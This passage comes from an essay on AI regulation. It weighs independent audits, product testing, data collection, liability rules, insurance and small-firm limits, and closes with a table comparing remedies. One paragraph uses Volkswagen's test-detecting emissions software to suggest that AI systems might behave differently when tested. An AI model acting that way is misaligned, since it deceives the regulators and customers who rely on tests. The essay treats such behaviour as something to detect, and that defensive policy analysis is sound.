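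Audits can fail if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and their plants cut their pollution.

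This is stronger evidence than most studies of regulation offer, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. That system is also a better model for AI than an audit whose terms the developer negotiates. An AI auditor would have a harder job, though, because people can disagree about whether a chatbot has become too flattering, whereas a pollution limit is a number.

Auditors should also test the product that customers use. In 2014, researchers from West Virginia University drove diesel Volkswagens with portable measuring equipment and found that one emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The cars had passed official laboratory tests because their software detected the tests and reduced emissions during them. An outside researcher could find similar behaviour in an AI system by sending ordinary requests through an ordinary customer account.

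The EU code helps such researchers because its signatories commit to give qualified outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for research done in good faith. But this access concerns the most serious risks. Someone investigating whether a hiring tool has become less fair would need applicant records, and the employer may be the only one who has them.

Governments could collect such records themselves. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) propose that governments gather information on who uses AI, how people use it and what harm follows. They point to Britain's statistics office, which receives anonymised payment data from card companies, and to transport safety boards, which have sharply reduced deaths in high-income countries but not elsewhere. Investigating accidents may do little good where nobody has the money or authority to act on the findings.

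Privacy is a serious objection, as Stein and Dunlop acknowledge. A government that could read everyone's conversations with chatbots would threaten political freedom. But a regulator could find many changes in a model by repeating a fixed set of test questions, without reading any private conversations. Studying effects on people does require personal data, but using a small protected sample is easier to defend than scanning everyone's conversations.

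Data protection law sometimes keeps companies from checking their AI for bias. The Omnibus lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Strict safeguards apply, and most organisations that gain this permission have no duty to use it. If many still don't check, data protection law will be a weaker explanation for their failure to do so.

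### Liability for outcomes

A court can hold a company liable for harm without proof of what the company knew. But an AI system often has both a developer and an operator, and which of them is held liable affects who looks for problems. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a developer that can spend resources to make its system more accurate and an expert who can spend resources to check its answers.

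Suppose a surgeon asks an AI system whether to operate. Operating is worth $20,000 to the surgeon, but for 30% of patients it would do $100,000 of harm and cost the surgeon another $5,000 in reputation. The system gives a reliable, correct answer 80% of the time. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its answer is right only by chance. In the notation of the model, $q = 0.3$ is the chance that operating would be harmful and $\rho = 0.8$ is the system's reliability. If the system recommends operating, the chance that it has hallucinated is

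$$\frac{(1-\rho)/2}{(1-q)(1+\rho)/2 + q(1-\rho)/2} = \frac{0.10}{0.66} \approx 15\%$$

If the surgeon is liable and discovers a hallucination, operating has an expected cost of $0.3 \times 105{,}000 = \$31{,}500$ and a gain of $20,000, so the surgeon will not operate and saves $11,500. A perfect check is worth about $1,700 each time the system recommends operating ($0.15 \times 11{,}500$).

If the developer is liable, the surgeon risks only the $5,000 in reputation. Operating then has an expected cost of $1,500 and is worth $20,000. The surgeon would therefore operate even after discovering a hallucination, which makes the check worthless.

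Making operators liable can weaken the developer's incentive to invest in accuracy. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, experts cannot see how much the developer has invested, so only liability gives the developer a reason to invest. They therefore conclude that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor. Once the technology is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary, they favour making the developer liable.

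In the model, a more accurate system may also lead experts to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile, and better human checking can reduce the developer's investment. De Chiara and colleagues consider a compromise in which the developer pays only if the expert has checked the answer. This gives both the developer and the expert a reason to be careful, but a court must be able to establish whether the expert checked.

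The model is theoretical and covers only single answers from a system whose accuracy the developer sets once. If later updates can make the system worse, some checks remain worthwhile even after it becomes reliable.

The EU puts much of the liability on manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that its later updates introduce. Courts must presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

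The first presumption makes it less useful to hide test results, but a company that never tested has nothing to hand over. The directive is also limited to injury, damaged property and lost data. A job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

### Small firms and firms that cannot pay

Liability has little effect on a company that cannot pay. If a company with only $10 million causes $40 million of harm, strict liability costs it at most $10 million. With a 30% chance that someone traces the harm to it, the expected cost is $3 million, well below the $9 million cost of looking. Heavy liability may also lead large companies to leave dangerous work to small ones that can go bankrupt. In 1990, the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins linked growth in the number of small companies in hazardous American industries to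 this motive.

De Chiara and colleagues cite a partial solution by Hay and Spier, in which the manufacturer pays whatever the user of its product cannot. Compulsory insurance is another. Yin, Kunreuther and White studied American petrol stations in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011). When one state closed its public fund for cleaning up leaks, owners had to buy insurance from private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20%. Insurers could similarly charge less to AI companies that test after every update, although insurers have little past data for setting prices.

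Duties to monitor also burden small companies more, because a 1,770-case test costs about the same however many customers a company has. The AI Act therefore sets lower maximum fines and simpler procedures for smaller companies, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that the Omnibus gives some mid-sized ones more flexibility in monitoring. But patients are no safer at a small hospital, so it would be better for the developer to test each update once and share the results, leaving small deployers to check only what depends on their own users and data.

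### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on the company's decision | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to monitor | Penalises not looking | Mostly theory; bank validation has a mixed record | Companies can run weak tests |
| Duty to report | Penalises staying silent | 13.6% of medical device reports were late | Often begins only when the company knows |
| Safe harbour | Lowers the cost of knowing | EPA disclosers improved, but reported mostly minor violations | Serious problems may stay hidden |
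| Confidential reporting | Protects the employee who speaks up | More than two million aviation reports | Cannot show how common a problem is |
| Outside detection | Makes harm easier to trace | Independent auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly | Needs access, money and sometimes private data |
| Liability for outcomes | Charges the company for harm whatever it knew | Mostly theory; insurance reduced fuel leaks | Fails if nobody traces the harm or the company cannot pay |

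Outside detection is the remedy with the strongest experimental support and the one that most directly makes an accurate test worth having. Burnat and Davidson's model also supported independent audits. But outside detection may not be enough alone. If it raises $s$ from 0.1 to 0.3 in the example of harm that is hard to trace, missing a change costs the company 6 million on average and finding one still costs 7 million, so the company would rather miss it.

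A safe harbour alone fails too. If it cuts the cost of knowing from 5 million to 1 million, finding a change costs 3 million, while missing one costs 2 million. With both remedies, finding a change still costs 3 million, but missing one costs 6 million. The company would then pay for an accurate test even without a penalty for ignorance, because looking costs 5 million in total, less than the 6 million cost of missing a change.

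Such a large cut in the cost of knowing would be hard to achieve fairly. Much of that cost may be compensation for people the product has already harmed, and a safe harbour that cancelled it would leave them with nothing. Regulators could instead waive only the fines, and insurers could cover the compensation when a company found the fault itself and reported it promptly. Insurers would have to offer less generous cover to companies that had never checked for faults, or companies would have no reason to test.
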